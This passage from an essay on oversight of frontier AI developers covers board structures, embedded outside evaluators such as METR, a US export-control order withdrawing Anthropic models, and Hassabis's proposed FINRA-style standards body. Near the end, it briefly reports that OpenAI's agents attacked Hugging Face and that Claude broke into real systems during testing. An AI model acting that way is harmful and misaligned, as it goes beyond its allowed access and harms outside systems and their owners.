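The founders' block of votes keeps investors who want faster growth from electing three directors and then trying to persuade the others. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also helps, because it lets directors put safety ahead of profit without losing a lawsuit to shareholders. Neither arrangement protects anyone from the founders. Once most of the founders have left and their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace most of it in a single year.

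### Assessors inside the companies

A body that oversees a developer needs to know what the developer is doing. In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders look inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

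OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Even a short delay matters when the leading companies are about a month apart. If a report on a dangerous model comes out six weeks late, the company may already have replaced the model.

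"Narrow" has also been interpreted loosely, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment showed. Readers who know the company removed the best evidence can give the conclusions less weight or press for a government body to see the full version.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't tell them to leave, and their agency can order it to change what it is doing. By Mowshowitz's reading of the share-offering document, embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing frontier AI development that Anthropic will carry out alone, and the part that slows Anthropic the least.

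Assessors can do some good even without a veto. People usually take more care over records that an outsider will read, which is how Anthropic found its fourth break-in. But someone else has to act on what the assessors find, and so far that has mostly been the company itself.

### What governments have done

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, because officials were worried about what the models could do in a cyberattack. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established rules or procedure to follow, before the models returned on 1 July. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

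The government made a leading developer take its best products off the market overnight, and a rival changed its plans as a result. No board, trust or assessor has done anything comparable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted a wholly hands-off approach was no longer tenable.

Export controls were a crude tool, though. They are meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers and include no test of whether a model is safe enough to release. The order also stopped customers from using the models but would do nothing about an accident during training. And a government that can block a product without published criteria can also lift the block for reasons unrelated to safety.

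The US government has already punished Anthropic for keeping a promise. Google and other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. The government has also stopped Anthropic from selling something that might have been dangerous. Anyone who fears a concentration of power should find the punishment alarming, even if they welcome the block on sales.

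#### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological risk and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

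He had decided that safety wasn't about governance structures, but his plan proposes one. The two views are compatible if he had given up only on structures inside a company. Project Mario lacked the owner's consent, which a regulator doesn't need. Three weeks after publishing the plan, he gave up the job that had been the basis of his influence.

Most of the money would come from the industry, which is the plan's most obvious weakness. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board and thinks the body needs a lot of money to hire good people and run large tests. But if three or four companies supply most of its budget, each has leverage over it. A compulsory fee set by the government would be safer than contributions the companies can withdraw. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the body, as it does FINRA,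 and notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to oversee a self-regulating organisation of this kind. The commission, whose expertise is in markets, would have to learn about AI.

A review before release would also have missed the worst accidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude broke into real systems during testing, when no customer was involved. The plan encourages good internal security, but its tests cover only what a company is about to sell. If the most dangerous models are the ones companies keep for their own research, the body would need the right to inspect those too.

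Altman and Amodei agree with much of the plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three leaders wanted independent testing before release and a single American-led body able to restrict dangerous models. They differ over how much power Washington should hold. Amodei favours a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, take it as settled that there will be a regulator and discuss how to design it. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, but it has not yet restricted any models.

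### Which checks have stopped a developer

A check counts here as having worked if somebody else stopped a developer from doing something it wanted to do. The June order is the clearest case. OpenAI's reversal in 2025 is probably another, although the company might have had other reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. In both cases the people applying the pressure had legal powers and didn't work for the company.

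Staff have sometimes held a leader to its promises without legal powers. In 2018 Google employees revolted over Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, which led the company to let the contract lapse and adopt its promise on weapons. The promise lasted seven years, and the protest of 2026 had not reversed the new deal by August. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used similar pressure to defeat a check on their chief executive. Employees are as able to protect a leader they like as to restrain one they distrust, and they will have less influence as AI takes over their work.

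The boards have a worse record. Project Mario's board never existed, Google's council had no powers, and OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive but could not keep him out. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are better designed. Neither has publicly tried to overrule its company's leaders, so they are untested, and it would be unfair to call them failures. But a founder who cites one of them as a reason for trust is assuming that it would work.

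A real test would require the trust to block a release worth billions, or the foundation to remove a popular chief executive, and the decision to still stand a week later. The embedded assessors could make the decision more likely to last by giving directors evidence to show the staff. OpenAI's board didn't show its staff such evidence in 2023. A law requiring every frontier developer to obey the same ruling could also help, because employees would then have no laxer company to leave for.
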